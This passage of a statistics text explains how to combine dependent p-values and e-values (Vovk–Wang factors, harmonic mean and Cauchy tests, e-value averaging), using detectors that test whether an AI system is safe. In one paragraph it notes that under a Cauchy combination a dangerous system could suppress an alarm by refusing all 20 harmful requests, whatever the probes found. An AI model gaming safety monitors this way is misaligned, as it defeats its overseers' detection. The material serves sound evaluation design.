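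The argument about false alarms fails here because very small p-values have such large reciprocals that the average of 1/u between 0 and q is infinite. However, we can cap the reciprocals without changing any decision. Suppose the rule rejects when the harmonic mean is t or less, which means that the K reciprocals add up to at least K/t. A single p-value of t/K or less is enough for that, so we can replace every reciprocal above K/t by K/t.

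After this change, each reciprocal averages at most (1 + ln(Kq/t))/q over the false alarms. In every false alarm the mean of the K capped reciprocals is at least 1/t. Writing f for q/t, the factor by which the false alarm rate can exceed t, we get

f ≤ 1 + ln K + ln f.

This limits f to 3.99 for five p-values and to 7.64 for a hundred. Because ln f grows much more slowly than ln K, the factor needed grows roughly like ln K.

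Vovk and Wang give the exact factor as (y + K)²/((y + 1)K), where y is the positive solution of y² = K((y + 1) ln(y + 1) − y). For K = 5, y is 6.76 and the factor is 3.56.

Their table lists the factor as a multiple of ln K, and the multiple falls slowly towards 1.

| Number of p-values | Multiple of ln K | Factor for the harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.21 | 3.56 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 4.56 |
| 100 | 1.62 | 7.46 |
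| 400 | 1.51 | 9.07 |

An earlier version of the paper, Vovk and Wang (2018), prints the same multiples under a heading that presents them as the factors themselves. Using 2.21 as the factor for five p-values would give a combined value of 0.026 for the danger signals instead of the correct 0.042. We can tell that 2.21 is too small because the harmonic mean is never larger than the geometric mean, so its factor must be at least the 2.70 that the geometric mean needs.

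Some statisticians use the harmonic mean of the p-values with a smaller correction, or with none, as an approximate test at very small significance levels, but this test is not valid under every form of dependence.

### One family from the maximum to Bonferroni

All of these averages belong to a single family. For a number r, the generalised mean raises each p-value to the power r, averages the results and takes the rth root:

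M_r = ((p₁^r + … + p_K^r)/K)^(1/r)

The power mean of the p-values with exponent r is the ordinary mean when r = 1 and the harmonic mean when r = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as r approaches 0, the largest p-value as r goes to plus infinity, and the smallest p-value as r goes to minus infinity.

Vovk and Wang give a worst-case factor for every r. For r above −1, the argument about false alarms applies. The average of u^r between 0 and q is q^r/(r + 1), so a factor of (r + 1)^(1/r) is enough for any number of p-values. For r below −1, the factor is r/(r + 1) × K^(1 + 1/r), which depends on K. As r goes to minus infinity, this factor approaches K and the rule approaches Bonferroni's.

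| Average | r | Factor for 5 p-values | Factor for 100 p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | ∞ | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic mean | 2 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 3.56 | 7.46 |
| Mean with r = −2 | −2 | 4.47 | 20 |
| Minimum (Bonferroni) | −∞ | 5 | 100 |

The factors for r = −2 come from the general formula, which is always safe but gives slightly larger factors than necessary when K is small. Further down the table, the average falls towards the smallest p-value while the factor rises, so whether their product rises or falls depends on the p-values.

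The family also gives a simple factor for the harmonic mean. Because M_r never decreases as r increases, a factor that works for some r below −1 also works for the harmonic mean. The smallest of these factors is e ln K, which occurs at r = ln K/(1 − ln K), where r/(r + 1) equals ln K and K^(1 + 1/r) equals e. For five p-values this is 4.37, somewhat more than the exact factor of 3.56.

Vovk and Wang show that, for every rule in the family, a factor that is large enough at one significance level is large enough at all of them. Teams usually care about only one level, such as 5%, but they can't use a smaller factor than they would need for all levels.

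### Which evidence suits which rule

The table below applies the rules to the five danger signals and to two other patterns from section 2. It also includes Simes's value as the lower limit for symmetric rules, not as a valid result.

| Rule | The five danger signals | One at 0.0001, four at 0.5 | Five at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simes's value (lower limit) | 0.015 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Bonferroni | 0.015 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
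| Hommel | 0.034 | 0.0011 | 0.114 |
| Harmonic mean × 3.56 | 0.042 | 0.0018 | 0.178 |
| Rüger with k = 3 | 0.067 | 0.83 | 0.083 |
| Geometric mean × e | 0.099 | 0.25 | 0.136 |
| Arithmetic mean × 2 | 0.181 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Bonferroni's rule works best when one signal is far stronger than the rest. In the second pattern it gives 0.0005, well below the 0.008 from Fisher's method, even though Fisher's method assumes independence. When the signals agree on a moderate value, Bonferroni gives the worst result in the table. Twice the mean does better when the signals agree than when one stands out, and it is sensitive to large p-values. With five signals at the 5% level, a single p-value above 0.125 prevents it from rejecting, however small the other four are. In the running example, the rule-based monitor's p-value of 0.30 prevents rejection.

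Hommel's rule and the harmonic mean fall between these extremes. They come close to Bonferroni's result when one signal dominates, and they lose less than it does when several signals are similar. The scaled harmonic mean gives a lower combined p-value than Bonferroni's rule when the ratios of the smallest p-value to each of the K p-values add up to more than the harmonic factor. For five signals the sum must be above 3.56, so at least four of the five must be close to the smallest. The sum for the danger signals is 1.27, so Bonferroni's rule gives the lower p-value. For a hundred signals the sum must be above 7.46, so eight signals tied for the smallest are enough. The harmonic mean is therefore much more useful with many signals than with five.

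With only two p-values, there is no reason to use an average. Twice their mean is p₁ + p₂, which is never less than Bonferroni's result, twice the smaller p-value. Vovk and colleagues show that Bonferroni's rule is the only valid symmetric rule for two p-values that no other such rule improves on. With three or more, the scaled harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means each give the best result for some sets of p-values. Hommel's rule and the scaled averages can all be improved without losing validity, but the improved versions are harder to state.

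Dependence matters for this choice because strongly dependent tests tend to have similar p-values, and averages do well on those. Vovk and Wang simulated 50 and 400 tests of a false null hypothesis, each with a test statistic shifted by three standard deviations, and compared the average combined p-values over 1,000 runs. When the statistics had pairwise correlations of 0.01 or 0.25, Bonferroni's rule did well and improved with more tests. At a correlation of 0.81, the arithmetic and geometric means did well, while Bonferroni's rule got worse with more tests.

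As a rough guide, they recommend the harmonic mean over Bonferroni's rule when dependence may be substantial, and the geometric or arithmetic mean when dependence is certain to be very strong. The simulation covers a single model in which all the tests are equally good. Bonferroni's rule would work better for a set of detectors in which one probe is much better than the others, even if the correlation were high.

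*MATCH* (2026), a paper on hypothesis tests for non-Euclidean data, compares several rules for combining the p-values from 20 repetitions of a test with a sample size of 200. The Cauchy combination test, which is not worst-case valid, had the highest power. Bonferroni's rule came next, ahead of the harmonic mean.

### Choosing a rule in advance

Each guarantee holds only if the team chose the rule before looking at the p-values. Trying every rule and reporting the smallest result would repeat the mistake of treating Simes's value as valid. The team also can't use some of the signals to choose a rule for the rest, because seeing one p-value can change the distribution of the others if the signals are dependent, as Vovk and Wang point out. With the pair P₁ and P₂ above, a team that knows P₁ knows P₂ exactly.

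A team that can't predict the pattern can hedge by applying two rules and doubling the smaller result, which is Bonferroni's rule applied to the two combined p-values. Vovk and Wang show that when Bonferroni's rule is paired with either the arithmetic or the geometric mean, the factor of 2 can't be lowered by any constant proportion for large K. For the danger signals, both pairings give 0.030. In the simulations, the pairing with the geometric mean was often only slightly worse than the better of its two components, so it is a good choice when the correlation could be anything.

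The team can also use weights to reflect prior knowledge about the detectors. For a weighted arithmetic mean, the factor stays at 2 as long as no weight is above one half. If the largest weight w is above one half, the factor falls to 1/w. Giving the first probe a weight of 0.8 and the other four signals 0.05 each produces a combined p-value of 0.003 + (0.05/0.8) × 0.45 = 0.031, compared with 0.181 for the unweighted version. The result then depends mostly on the first probe, so the weighting helps only if the team was right to trust it.

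The same factor of 2 also allows a correction for tests with only a few possible p-values. The test with 20 harmful requests is one of these, and it is stricter than necessary because the p-value for five compliances includes the whole probability of getting exactly five. The mid p-value counts only half of that probability, which lowers the result from 0.043 to 0.027. It isn't a valid p-value on its own, but Ramdas and Wang show that mid p-values satisfy the same condition as averages of p-values. A team can therefore double the arithmetic mean of mid p-values and keep its guarantee.

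### Improvements from random order and random thresholds

Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas (2024) show in *Combining exchangeable p-values* that essentially all existing rules for arbitrary dependence can be strictly improved if the p-values are exchangeable or the analyst accepts some added randomness. P-values are exchangeable if shuffling them does not change their joint distribution. P-values from many random splits of one dataset can be exchangeable, but those from two probes, a grader used twice and a rule-based monitor are not. An analyst can make any p-values exchangeable by putting them in random order, but the combined result may then depend on the order.

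Ramdas and Wang describe a test that compares the arithmetic mean of the p-values with a random threshold. The analyst draws the threshold uniformly between 0 and 2a, independently of the data, and rejects if the mean is below it. The fixed-threshold test rejects when the mean is a/2 or less. At the 5% level, the fixed threshold is 0.025 and the random one lies between 0 and 0.10. The five signals have a mean of 0.0906, which is above the fixed threshold but falls below the random one 9.4% of the time. A mean of 0.02 is below the fixed threshold but falls below the random one only 80% of the time. Two teams with identical evidence could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same AI system, which is hard to defend when the decision is whether to raise an alarm. Ramdas and Wang call randomisation generally undesirable in testing.

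### Combining in layers

The output of a valid rule is a valid p-value, so a team can combine signals in stages. Such a rule completes the procedure from section 2, which needed one for the detectors within each batch. Bonferroni's rule gives 2 × 0.003 = 0.006 for the two signals that share the first set of prompts, and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for the three signals from the longer tasks.

If the team can justify treating the two batches as independent whenever the system is safe, it can combine these values with Fisher's method, which gives 0.0059. Otherwise, it can apply Bonferroni's rule again and get 2 × 0.006 = 0.012. This is below the 0.015 limit for symmetric rules because each signal in the first batch receives a quarter of the level and each signal in the second receives a sixth. The advantage is legitimate if the team grouped the signals by how it collected the data, not by where the small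 p-values appeared.

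## The harmonic mean and Cauchy combination tests

Two popular tests use the harmonic mean, or something very close to it, without the worst-case factor, which is 3.56 for five p-values. Daniel Wilson's harmonic mean test of 2019 treats the harmonic mean as an approximate p-value. The Cauchy combination test, which Yaowu Liu and Jun Xie published in 2020, does almost the same calculation in a different form. For the five danger signals, both give about 0.012.

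This is below 0.015, the lowest value that any symmetric worst-case valid rule can give for these signals, so neither test is worst-case valid. Both are only asymptotically valid, meaning they keep the promised false alarm rate in the limit as the level approaches zero, under certain conditions on the dependence.

### The two formulas

Wilson's test compares the harmonic mean of the p-values directly with the significance level, an approximation meant for small levels. I. J. Good had suggested the harmonic mean as a rule of thumb in 1958.

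Liu and Xie's test replaces each p-value with tan((0.5 − p)π). A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, smaller p-values become positive, and larger ones become negative. The test then averages these numbers to get T and converts the average back into a p-value:

combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

| Danger signal's p-value | 1/p | tan((0.5 − p)π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 333.3 | 106.10 |
| 0.02 | 50.0 | 15.89 |
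| 0.04 | 25.0 | 7.92 |
| 0.09 | 11.1 | 3.44 |
| 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.73 |
| Average | 84.6 | 26.82 |
| Combined p-value | 0.0118 | 0.0119 |

The results agree because tan((0.5 − p)π) is close to 1/(πp) when p is small, so the last column is roughly the middle one divided by π. The final step of the Cauchy test cancels this factor of π. The two tests differ noticeably only when some of the p-values are large.

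### Why correlation matters so little at small levels

In both columns, the first probe supplies 79% of the total. To see why this protects the test against correlation, suppose that a safe system's p-values are uniform, and write X for 1/p. X is above 1,000 when p is below 0.001, which happens with probability 0.001. In general, X exceeds x with probability 1/x. Statisticians call this distribution heavy-tailed because extremely large values are rare, but far less rare than under a normal distribution.

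The harmonic mean test at the 0.1% level rejects when the average of the five X values reaches 1,000, which means their sum reaches 5,000. If the signals are independent, when the sum reaches 5,000 it is nearly always because a single X exceeds 5,000, which requires a p-value below 0.0002. Each of the five signals has a 0.0002 chance of this, so the total probability is about 0.001.

Now suppose the signals are five copies of one result. Their average equals X, which reaches 1,000 with probability exactly 0.001. The team has one chance of a false alarm instead of five, but that chance is five times as large.

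Partial overlap gives the same answer. Suppose the two signals from the first set of prompts always share one p-value, and the three from the longer tasks share another that is independent of the first. The pair contributes 2X to the sum, so it reaches 5,000 alone if its p-value is below 0.0004. The other three reach 5,000 alone if their p-value is below 0.0006. The probabilities of these two events also add up to 0.001.

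The argument depends on how heavy the tail is. If the test used 1/√p instead, X would exceed x with probability 1/x², and the two extremes, independent signals and identical copies, would no longer match. A cutoff chosen for independent signals would then give five copies up to five times the intended false alarm rate. With 1/p², the tail is heavier, and the rate for five copies is only 45% of the intended rate. In *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence*, Gui, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe the tail by an index γ, where X exceeds x with probability roughly proportional to x^(−γ). They prove that tests with γ at or below 1 are asymptotically valid for a broad class of dependence structures. Within that range, γ = 1 gives the most power. As γ approaches 0, the test becomes Bonferroni's rule.

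The Cauchy test also has exactly the promised false alarm rate at every level when the p-values are independent or identical. If p is uniform, tan((0.5 − p)π) follows the standard Cauchy distribution, and the average of independent standard Cauchy variables is again standard Cauchy. So is the average of identical copies. Chen and colleagues prove that, within two broad classes of combination rules, only the Cauchy and Simes rules have the same threshold under independence and perfect dependence.

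The harmonic mean test lacks this property. If two p-values are independent and uniform, their harmonic mean is at most a with probability

a + (a²/2) × ln(2/a − 1).

At the 5% level this probability is 5.46%, at the 1% level 1.03%, and at the 0.1% level 0.1004%. The excess comes from cases where two moderately small p-values reach the cutoff together, which become relatively rarer as the level falls. The excess grows with the number of tests, so Wilson also gives an adjusted version that becomes exact as the number of independent tests increases. For a 5% false alarm rate, its cutoff for the harmonic mean is 0.040 with 10 tests and 0.036 with 100. For a 0.1% rate, the cutoff is 0.00099 with either number. For the five danger signals, a correction that assumes independence would raise the result only from 0.0118 to about 0.0125.

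### What Liu and Xie proved

Liu and Xie proved that the false alarm rate divided by the level approaches 1 as the level approaches 0. According to Yang and Xue (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing*, the theorem assumes that the number of tests is fixed and that every pair of test statistics follows a bivariate normal distribution.

These results rely mainly on the test statistics being normal. If two normal test statistics have a correlation of 0.5 and one has a p-value below 0.05, the probability that the other does too is 24%. At a threshold of 0.001, the probability is only 5.4%, and it approaches zero as the threshold shrinks. This property, called asymptotic independence, means that extreme results from normal statistics behave almost as if they were independent, unless the correlation is exactly 1.

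The title of Liu and Xie's paper, however, describes its calculation as working "under arbitrary dependency structures", and later papers have repeated the phrase. Long and colleagues used a similar phrase in a 2023 title, although their theory also places conditions on how often p-values are small together. Chen, Xu and Gao (2025), in *Truncated Cauchy Combination Test*, write that their version of the test needs no assumption about correlations, but their proof adopts Liu and Xie's assumption of pairwise normality. Even with arbitrary correlations, that assumption allows a much smaller class of dependence than arbitrary dependence.

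In 10% of safe runs, the p-values of the two detectors from section 2 add up to 0.1, so their ordinary mean is 0.05. The harmonic mean of two positive numbers is never more than their ordinary mean, so in those runs it is at most 0.05. The harmonic mean test at the 5% level therefore has a false alarm rate of 10%. The Cauchy test has the same rate, because in those runs the average of the two transformed p-values is always at least as large as the transform of 0.05.

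A stricter level repairs the problem for these two detectors:

| Level of the harmonic mean test | False alarm rate for this pair |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.1005% |

But a different pair, whose p-values add up to 0.002 in 0.2% of safe runs, has a false alarm rate of 0.2% at the 0.1% level. For every level, there is a pair whose false alarm rate is twice the level. Under the limit theorem, the approximation becomes good for any fixed set of detectors as the level falls, but no single level is low enough for every set. With five p-values, the worst-case false alarm rate of the uncorrected harmonic mean is 3.56 times the level, however small the level is.

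The bad pair is contrived, because whenever one detector's p-value is very low, the other's is fairly low but never equally low. A team that considers this pattern implausible may reasonably accept the risk of using these tests, but it then relies on a judgement about its detectors that Bonferroni's rule doesn't need.

### The dispute over Wilson's test

Wilson also proposed using the harmonic mean to search thousands of p-values for different hypotheses for the subsets that caused a rejection. For a subset containing a share w of all the p-values, the analyst would compare its harmonic mean with w times the level. Wilson claimed that this procedure controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false rejection, in the strong sense, which means that control holds whichever of the hypotheses are true. Weak control holds only if all of them are true.

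Goeman, Rosenblatt and Nichols disputed this in a 2019 letter, which also questioned the assumption of independence. Wilson issued a correction to the adjusted cutoff for subsets, which must depend on the total number of p-values and not only on the number in the subset. For example, suppose an analyst tests a group of 10 p-values out of 1,000 at the 5% level. The cutoff for 10 tests is 0.040, which would give the group a threshold of 0.040 × 10/1,000 = 0.00040. The corrected procedure uses the cutoff for 1,000 tests, 0.034, so the threshold is 0.00034.

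The part of the dispute about strong control doesn't affect the team with five danger signals, because all five bear on one null hypothesis. A false alarm is possible only if that hypothesis is true, so weak control is enough. The objection about independence does matter, because Wilson's adjustment comes from a limit theorem for sums of independent variables. It corrects the small excess under independence but doesn't protect against a pattern like the one above.

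### When extreme results occur together

Asymptotic independence is a questionable assumption for danger signals. Suppose one safe system in a hundred has a quirk that gives all five detectors the same p-value, while the signals are independent for other safe systems. Then, however small the threshold, when one detector's p-value falls below it, another's does too at least 1% of the time. Gui and colleagues use a similar mixture as an example of asymptotic dependence.

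Tail dependence can also arise in ordinary statistics. A t statistic divides a normal variable by an estimate of the noise, and if several tests share that estimate, one that is low by chance inflates all of them at once. Chakraborty, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *On the Universal Calibration of Heavy-tailed Combination Tests*, give the formula for the limiting probability that one such statistic is extreme when another is. With five degrees of freedom, this probability is 21% at a correlation of 0.5 and 5% even at a correlation of zero.

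Overlapping data has a similar effect. Gui and colleagues consider tests that each combine the results for a set of genes. The results for individual genes are normal and therefore asymptotically independent. If two sets of 30 genes share 15, the limiting probability that one has an extreme p-value when the other does is 15/30. Two AI detectors that summarise overlapping sets of transcripts could behave the same way.

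Both 2025 papers replace asymptotic independence with a weaker condition called multivariate regular variation. If each p-value has a threshold and all the thresholds shrink in the same proportion, the probability that at least one p-value falls below its threshold must eventually shrink in that proportion too. In effect, the pattern in which small p-values occur together has to stabilize as they approach zero. Independent, normal and t statistics all meet the condition, and Chakraborty and colleagues know of no simple, natural example that violates it. The contrived pairs above also meet it, so the condition still doesn't determine how small the level has to be.

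Under this condition, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the harmonic mean test is universally calibrated, meaning that its false alarm rate divided by the level approaches 1 for any pattern of coincidences. The grouping argument above is a special case. They also consider p-values transformed to nonnegative values with a tail index of 1. Among continuous combinations that double when every transformed value doubles, they prove that only weighted averages are universally calibrated. The maximum is also a continuous combination of this kind, and it corresponds to a close relative of Bonferroni's rule. In the limit, its false alarm rate is at most the level, with equality only under asymptotic independence.

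The Cauchy test's false positive rate also never exceeds the level in the limit, but the test is often conservative. With t statistics, a low noise estimate pushes positive values far up and negative values far down at the same time. The test then averages large positive terms with large negative ones, which prevents some false positives but also some true detections. In Chakraborty and colleagues' simulations with 3, 25 and 100 t statistics at the 5% level, the Cauchy test had less power than the harmonic mean test, especially when extreme values often coincided.

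Gui and colleagues prove that, in the limit, tests with γ = 1 are always at least as powerful as Bonferroni's rule. These tests are strictly more powerful only if at least two p-values are tied for the strongest signal, meaning that their chances of being extremely small are comparable, and these p-values are asymptotically dependent. If one detector is much better than the others, there is no gain in the limit.

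There is also no limiting gain over Bonferroni's rule for normal statistics with correlations below 1, the setting of Liu and Xie's theorem. At practical levels, the harmonic mean test does reject more often. The sum of the reciprocals is always larger than the reciprocal of the smallest p-value, so the harmonic mean is below Bonferroni's combined p-value. But under asymptotic independence, the additional rejections, both correct and false, become negligible as the level falls.

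Chakraborty and colleagues compared the harmonic mean with Bonferroni's rule on data from a US health survey, testing whether 28 blood measurements are related to people's oral health. They formed 100 random weighted sums of each group of measurements, tested each pair of sums for association, and combined the 100 p-values. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median result for 620 women was 0.08 with the harmonic mean and 0.35 with Bonferroni's rule. For 648 men, the medians were 0.01 and 0.04. The harmonic mean is preferable here because repeated projections of the same data produce overlapping tests, for which Bonferroni's rule is too strict. Its lower results aren't evidence in its favour, since it is always lower on the same p-values.

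Simulations by Gui and colleagues support the theory for as few as five tests. They used a t distribution and another dependence model with coinciding extremes, varied the strength of dependence from nearly none to nearly complete, and tested at levels of 5%, 0.5% and 0.05%. Combination tests with γ at or below 1 controlled the false alarm rate well, especially at the smaller levels. In the t model, Kost and McDermott's version of Brown's method exceeded the promised rate at the 0.5% level, even though it used the true correlations.

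### How a p-value near 1 cancels a strong signal

The Cauchy test turns p-values near 1 into large negative values, which can cancel the large positive values it gives p-values near 0. A p-value of 0.997 becomes −106.1, which exactly cancels the 106.1 from the first probe's p-value of 0.003. The table shows how the combined p-value varies with the rule-based monitor's result when the other four signals stay the same.

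| Monitor's p-value | Its Cauchy term | Cauchy test | Harmonic mean | Truncated Cauchy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.99 | −31.8 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.997 | −106.1 | 0.058 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.999 | −318.3 | 0.991 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 1 | −∞ | 1 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The monitor's large p-value hardly affects the harmonic mean, because its reciprocal is close to 1. In the Cauchy test, a single p-value near 1 can outweigh four small ones.

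Tests based on counts often give p-values of exactly 1. In the test with 20 harmful requests, a system that refuses all 20 gets a p-value of 1, because the probability of complying with at least zero requests is 1. A safe system with a compliance rate of 0.1 does this 12% of the time. If a team included this test in a Cauchy combination, a dangerous system could prevent the alarm by refusing all 20 requests, whatever the probes found.

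Chen, Xu and Gao avoid this by dropping every term with a p-value of 0.5 or more, while still dividing by the full number of tests. This removes only negative terms, so their combined p-value is never larger than the original one. They show the effect with 100 independent one-sided tests of whether a mean is above zero. The true means range from −c to c, so about half of the p-values are close to 1. As c increases, the power of the truncated test rises to 1, while the original test's power never exceeds 0.5 because the most extreme result dominates its sum, and that result could fall in either tail by chance.

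They also combined published results for 16,470 genetic variants by chromosome. On chromosome 12, the Cauchy test gave a p-value of 0.946 and the truncated test gave 0.124. On chromosome 3, which had a very strong signal, both gave about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

The truncated test has higher power partly because it raises slightly too many false alarms at the 5% level. Removing negative terms breaks the exact balance that made the Cauchy test correct under independence. Other versions reduce this problem. The half-Cauchy test uses a transform that is never negative and sets its cutoff so that the test is valid for independent p-values. Gui and colleagues found that it controlled the 5% level better than a truncated Cauchy test. Their own truncated version cuts the Cauchy distribution off at a chosen lower limit. If the limit removes the lowest 10% of the distribution, a p-value of 1 contributes −3.1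 and can no longer cancel a strong signal.

### Many tests at the 5% level

Most of the theory lets the level approach zero, but analysts often use these tests at 5%. Ota (2026), in *Fixed-Level Calibration of the Cauchy Combination Test*, keeps the level fixed and increases the number of tests K. The paper uses a model in which every pair of normal test statistics has the same correlation ρ because they all share one random factor. Liu and Xie's theorem applies to this model for any fixed K, so the Cauchy test is valid as the level approaches zero.

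At a fixed level, the combined test can fail badly when the test statistics share a random factor. If the factor is positive, it raises all the statistics slightly. Among thousands of tests, even a small shift makes extreme values noticeably more common, and these dominate the average. A negative factor has the opposite effect. If the correlation ρ stays the same as the number of tests K grows, the average settles at a value that depends on the shared factor, and the false alarm rate approaches a limit that depends on ρ and generally differs from the intended level. If ρ tends to zero so slowly that ρ × (ln K)³ grows without bound, the sign of the factor determines whether the test rejects, and the false alarm rate approaches one half.

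Ota proves that the Cauchy test has the correct false alarm rate in this limit if and only if ρ × (ln K)³ approaches zero. In simulations at the 5% level, the rate exceeded 15% when ρ × (ln K)³ was 100. That value corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.10 for 20,000 tests and 0.07 for 80,000.

The problem is milder with fewer tests. When Chen, Xu and Gao simulated 100 tests at the 5% level with correlations from 0 to 0.9, the false alarm rate was at most 8% for both the original and the truncated test. Ota's results concern large K and one-sided p-values, so they don't imply a similar failure for five danger signals. They matter more for a team that combines thousands of p-values, such as one per transcript.

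Ota's remedy keeps the statistic and raises the cutoff. The cutoff comes from the distribution of a Cauchy variable plus an independent normal variable with standard deviation 0.6 × √(ρ(ln K)³), rather than from the Cauchy distribution. In the simulations where the original test exceeded 15%, the corrected test stayed at or below about 7.5%. Ota also proves that the corrected test loses essentially no power where the original test is accurate.

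However, the correction needs an estimate of ρ, so it loses the main attraction of the Cauchy test. Ota estimates ρ from the sample variance of the z-scores, as in section 2. This estimate is precise with 20,000 tests, but with the five danger signals it is far too imprecise to help the team.

### Accurate inputs at very small levels

All these results also require accurate individual p-values. Yang and Xue point out that the error must be small relative to the p-value, because the smallest p-value dominates the sum. An error of 0.001 is harmless for a p-value of 0.3 but not for one of 0.0002. They show that a wrong reference distribution can ruin the combined test even if the tests are independent.

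Suppose a detector's score for safe systems follows a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, but the team calculates the p-value from a normal distribution. When the reported p-value is 0.01, the true one is 0.034, or 3.4 times as large. When the reported p-value is 0.0002, the true one is 0.0083, about 41 times as large. Lowering the significance level therefore makes the combination formula more accurate but can make its inputs much less accurate. Bonferroni's rule has the same weakness, since it depends entirely on the smallest p-value.

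## Averaging e-values

The average of several e-values is an e-value under any dependence among them, so it needs no correction factor, whereas an average of p-values must be doubled. The guarantee for averaged e-values also holds at every significance level, unlike those of the harmonic mean and Cauchy tests.

### Why the average is valid

Suppose five detectors each return an e-value for the null hypothesis that a system is safe. If the system is safe, each e-value has an expected value of at most 1. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the terms are dependent, so the five e-values have a sum with an expected value of at most 5 and an average with an expected value of at most 1. If the null hypothesis allows many distributions, the same argument applies under each of them.

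In betting terms, the team splits its dollar evenly, putting 20 cents on each of the five bets. Correlation changes how often the bets win together, and so how much the total payoff varies, but not the expected payoff. Vovk and Wang suggest averaging when several analysts study the same public dataset, because their results are bound to be related.

Suppose the five e-values are likelihood ratios of 40, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.5. Their average is 51/5 = 10.2, which is below the 20 needed at the 5% level but above the 10 needed at the 10% level. Vovk and Wang cite a rule of thumb from the statistician Harold Jeffreys that counts values between 10 and 31.6 as strong evidence.

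The team can use unequal stakes if it fixes them in advance. With half the dollar on the first detector and an eighth on each of the others, the result is 20 + 11/8 = 21.4, which justifies an alarm at the 5% level. With half on the last detector instead, the result is only 6.6.

### Why no symmetric rule does better

Vovk and Wang prove that whenever a valid symmetric rule returns more than 1, the average returns at least as much. Their proof relies on shuffling the results, as does the proof of the lower limit for p-value rules in section 3.

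A symmetric rule that always produces a valid e-value cannot return more than 10.2, the average of the five likelihood ratios. Suppose it returned 12; the same argument works for any number above 10.2. Consider five detectors that, on safe systems, return these five numbers in random order with probability 1/10.2, and otherwise all return 0. Each detector is equally likely to return any of the five numbers, so its expected value is 10.2 × 1/10.2 = 1, and it is valid on its own. The rule ignores order, so it returns 12 with probability 1/10.2, and it never returns less than 0. Its expected value is therefore at least 12/10.2 = 1.18, which exceeds the limit of 1 for an e-value.

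If the average is 1 or less, the imagined detectors can return the shuffled numbers every time, and the proof then shows that a symmetric rule can return at most 1. A symmetric rule can therefore beat the average only when neither result is evidence against the null hypothesis. For example, a bettor who keeps half the dollar and spreads the other half over the five bets ends with 5.6 here instead of 10.2, but would still have 0.5 if all five bets lost. Vovk and Wang show that for every valid symmetric rule, some fixed split of this kind does at least as well on every set of e-values.

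For p-values, Simes's value sets a similar limit, but no single valid rule reaches it everywhere. The average of e-values reaches its limit whenever the average is above 1, so a team with e-values doesn't have to guess whether one detector will stand out or several will agree. The e-value version of Bonferroni's rule divides the largest e-value by five, which gives 8 in the example. The e-value version of Rüger's rule multiplies the kth largest e-value by k/5, which gives 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.5 for k from two to five. None of these can exceed the average, because the k largest e-values add up to at least k times the kth largest.

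The limit also applies to a rule that only decides whether to reject. Suppose such a rule is symmetric and keeps the false rejection rate at or below 5% for any five e-values under any dependence. Then a variable that equals 20 when the rule rejects and 0 otherwise is also an e-value, so the rule can reject only when the average of the five is at least 20. The likelihood ratios 40, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 average 10.2, so no such rule can reject at the 5% level.

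### Rules that treat the e-values differently

*The only admissible way of merging arbitrary e-values* (Ruodu Wang, 2025) removes the symmetry condition. A valid rule is admissible if no other valid rule is at least as large everywhere and larger somewhere. Wang proves that the admissible rules are exactly the weighted averages of the e-values and the constant 1. The constant stands for money the bettor doesn't stake.

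Wang's proof uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that can be used to find the worst possible dependence between quantities whose individual distributions are known. Clerico (2025) proves the same result with a short geometric argument in *A simple geometric proof for the characterisation of e-merging functions*. For two e-values, one can picture their values as coordinates on a floor and the rule's output as a height above it.

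1. Choose some points on the floor and give them probabilities so that their average position is (1, 1). Each coordinate then has an expected value of 1, so the two coordinates are valid e-values. Since the rule is valid, its average height over these points is at most 1.
2. Now lay the lowest possible concave surface, one that never curves upwards, over the rule's graph. Its height at (1, 1) is the highest average that any choice of points in step 1 can approach, so it is at most 1.
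3. A flat plane can then lie on or above the whole surface while having height 1 at (1, 1). Its height at any point (e₁, e₂) is 1 + w₁(e₁ − 1) + w₂(e₂ − 1), where w₁ and w₂ are its slopes.
4. The rule never returns a negative number, so the plane never drops below zero over the floor. A negative slope would eventually take it below zero, so neither slope is negative. At (0, 0) its height is 1 − w₁ − w₂, so the slopes add up to at most 1.

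The plane is therefore a weighted average of e₁, e₂ and 1, and the rule never exceeds it. Unlike Wang's proof, Clerico's doesn't need to assume that the rule's output rises when an e-value rises.

### When multiplication is allowed

The product of the five likelihood ratios is 40 × 6 × 3 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 540, far above 20. If the e-values are independent, the product is also an e-value, because the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values.

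Dependence can break this guarantee. Suppose each of five detectors makes a fair bet, doubling its stake if a coin lands heads and losing it on tails. If all five bet on the same coin, the average of their e-values is 2 or 0, so its expected value is still 1. But the product is 32 with probability one half, so a test with a threshold of 20 raises a false alarm on half of all safe systems.

As noted in section 2, multiplying e-values doesn't require full independence, only that each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones. Statisticians call such e-values sequential. With sequential e-values, a bettor who puts all the winnings from one bet into the next faces a fair or unfavourable bet at every step, so the final capital has an expected value of at most 1. Vovk and Wang describe a series of laboratories, each ensuring that its e-value is valid given the results already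 reported.

A sequential bettor can also learn from earlier results. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, simulated 500 observations with a true mean of 0.3 and tested the null hypothesis that the mean was 0. Some bettors fixed the alternative in advance, wrongly at 0.1, or drew it at random for each observation. Others estimated it from the observations so far and, with enough data, had more power. Their e-values aren't independent, because they depend on earlier observations, but each bet is fair when the bettor places it.

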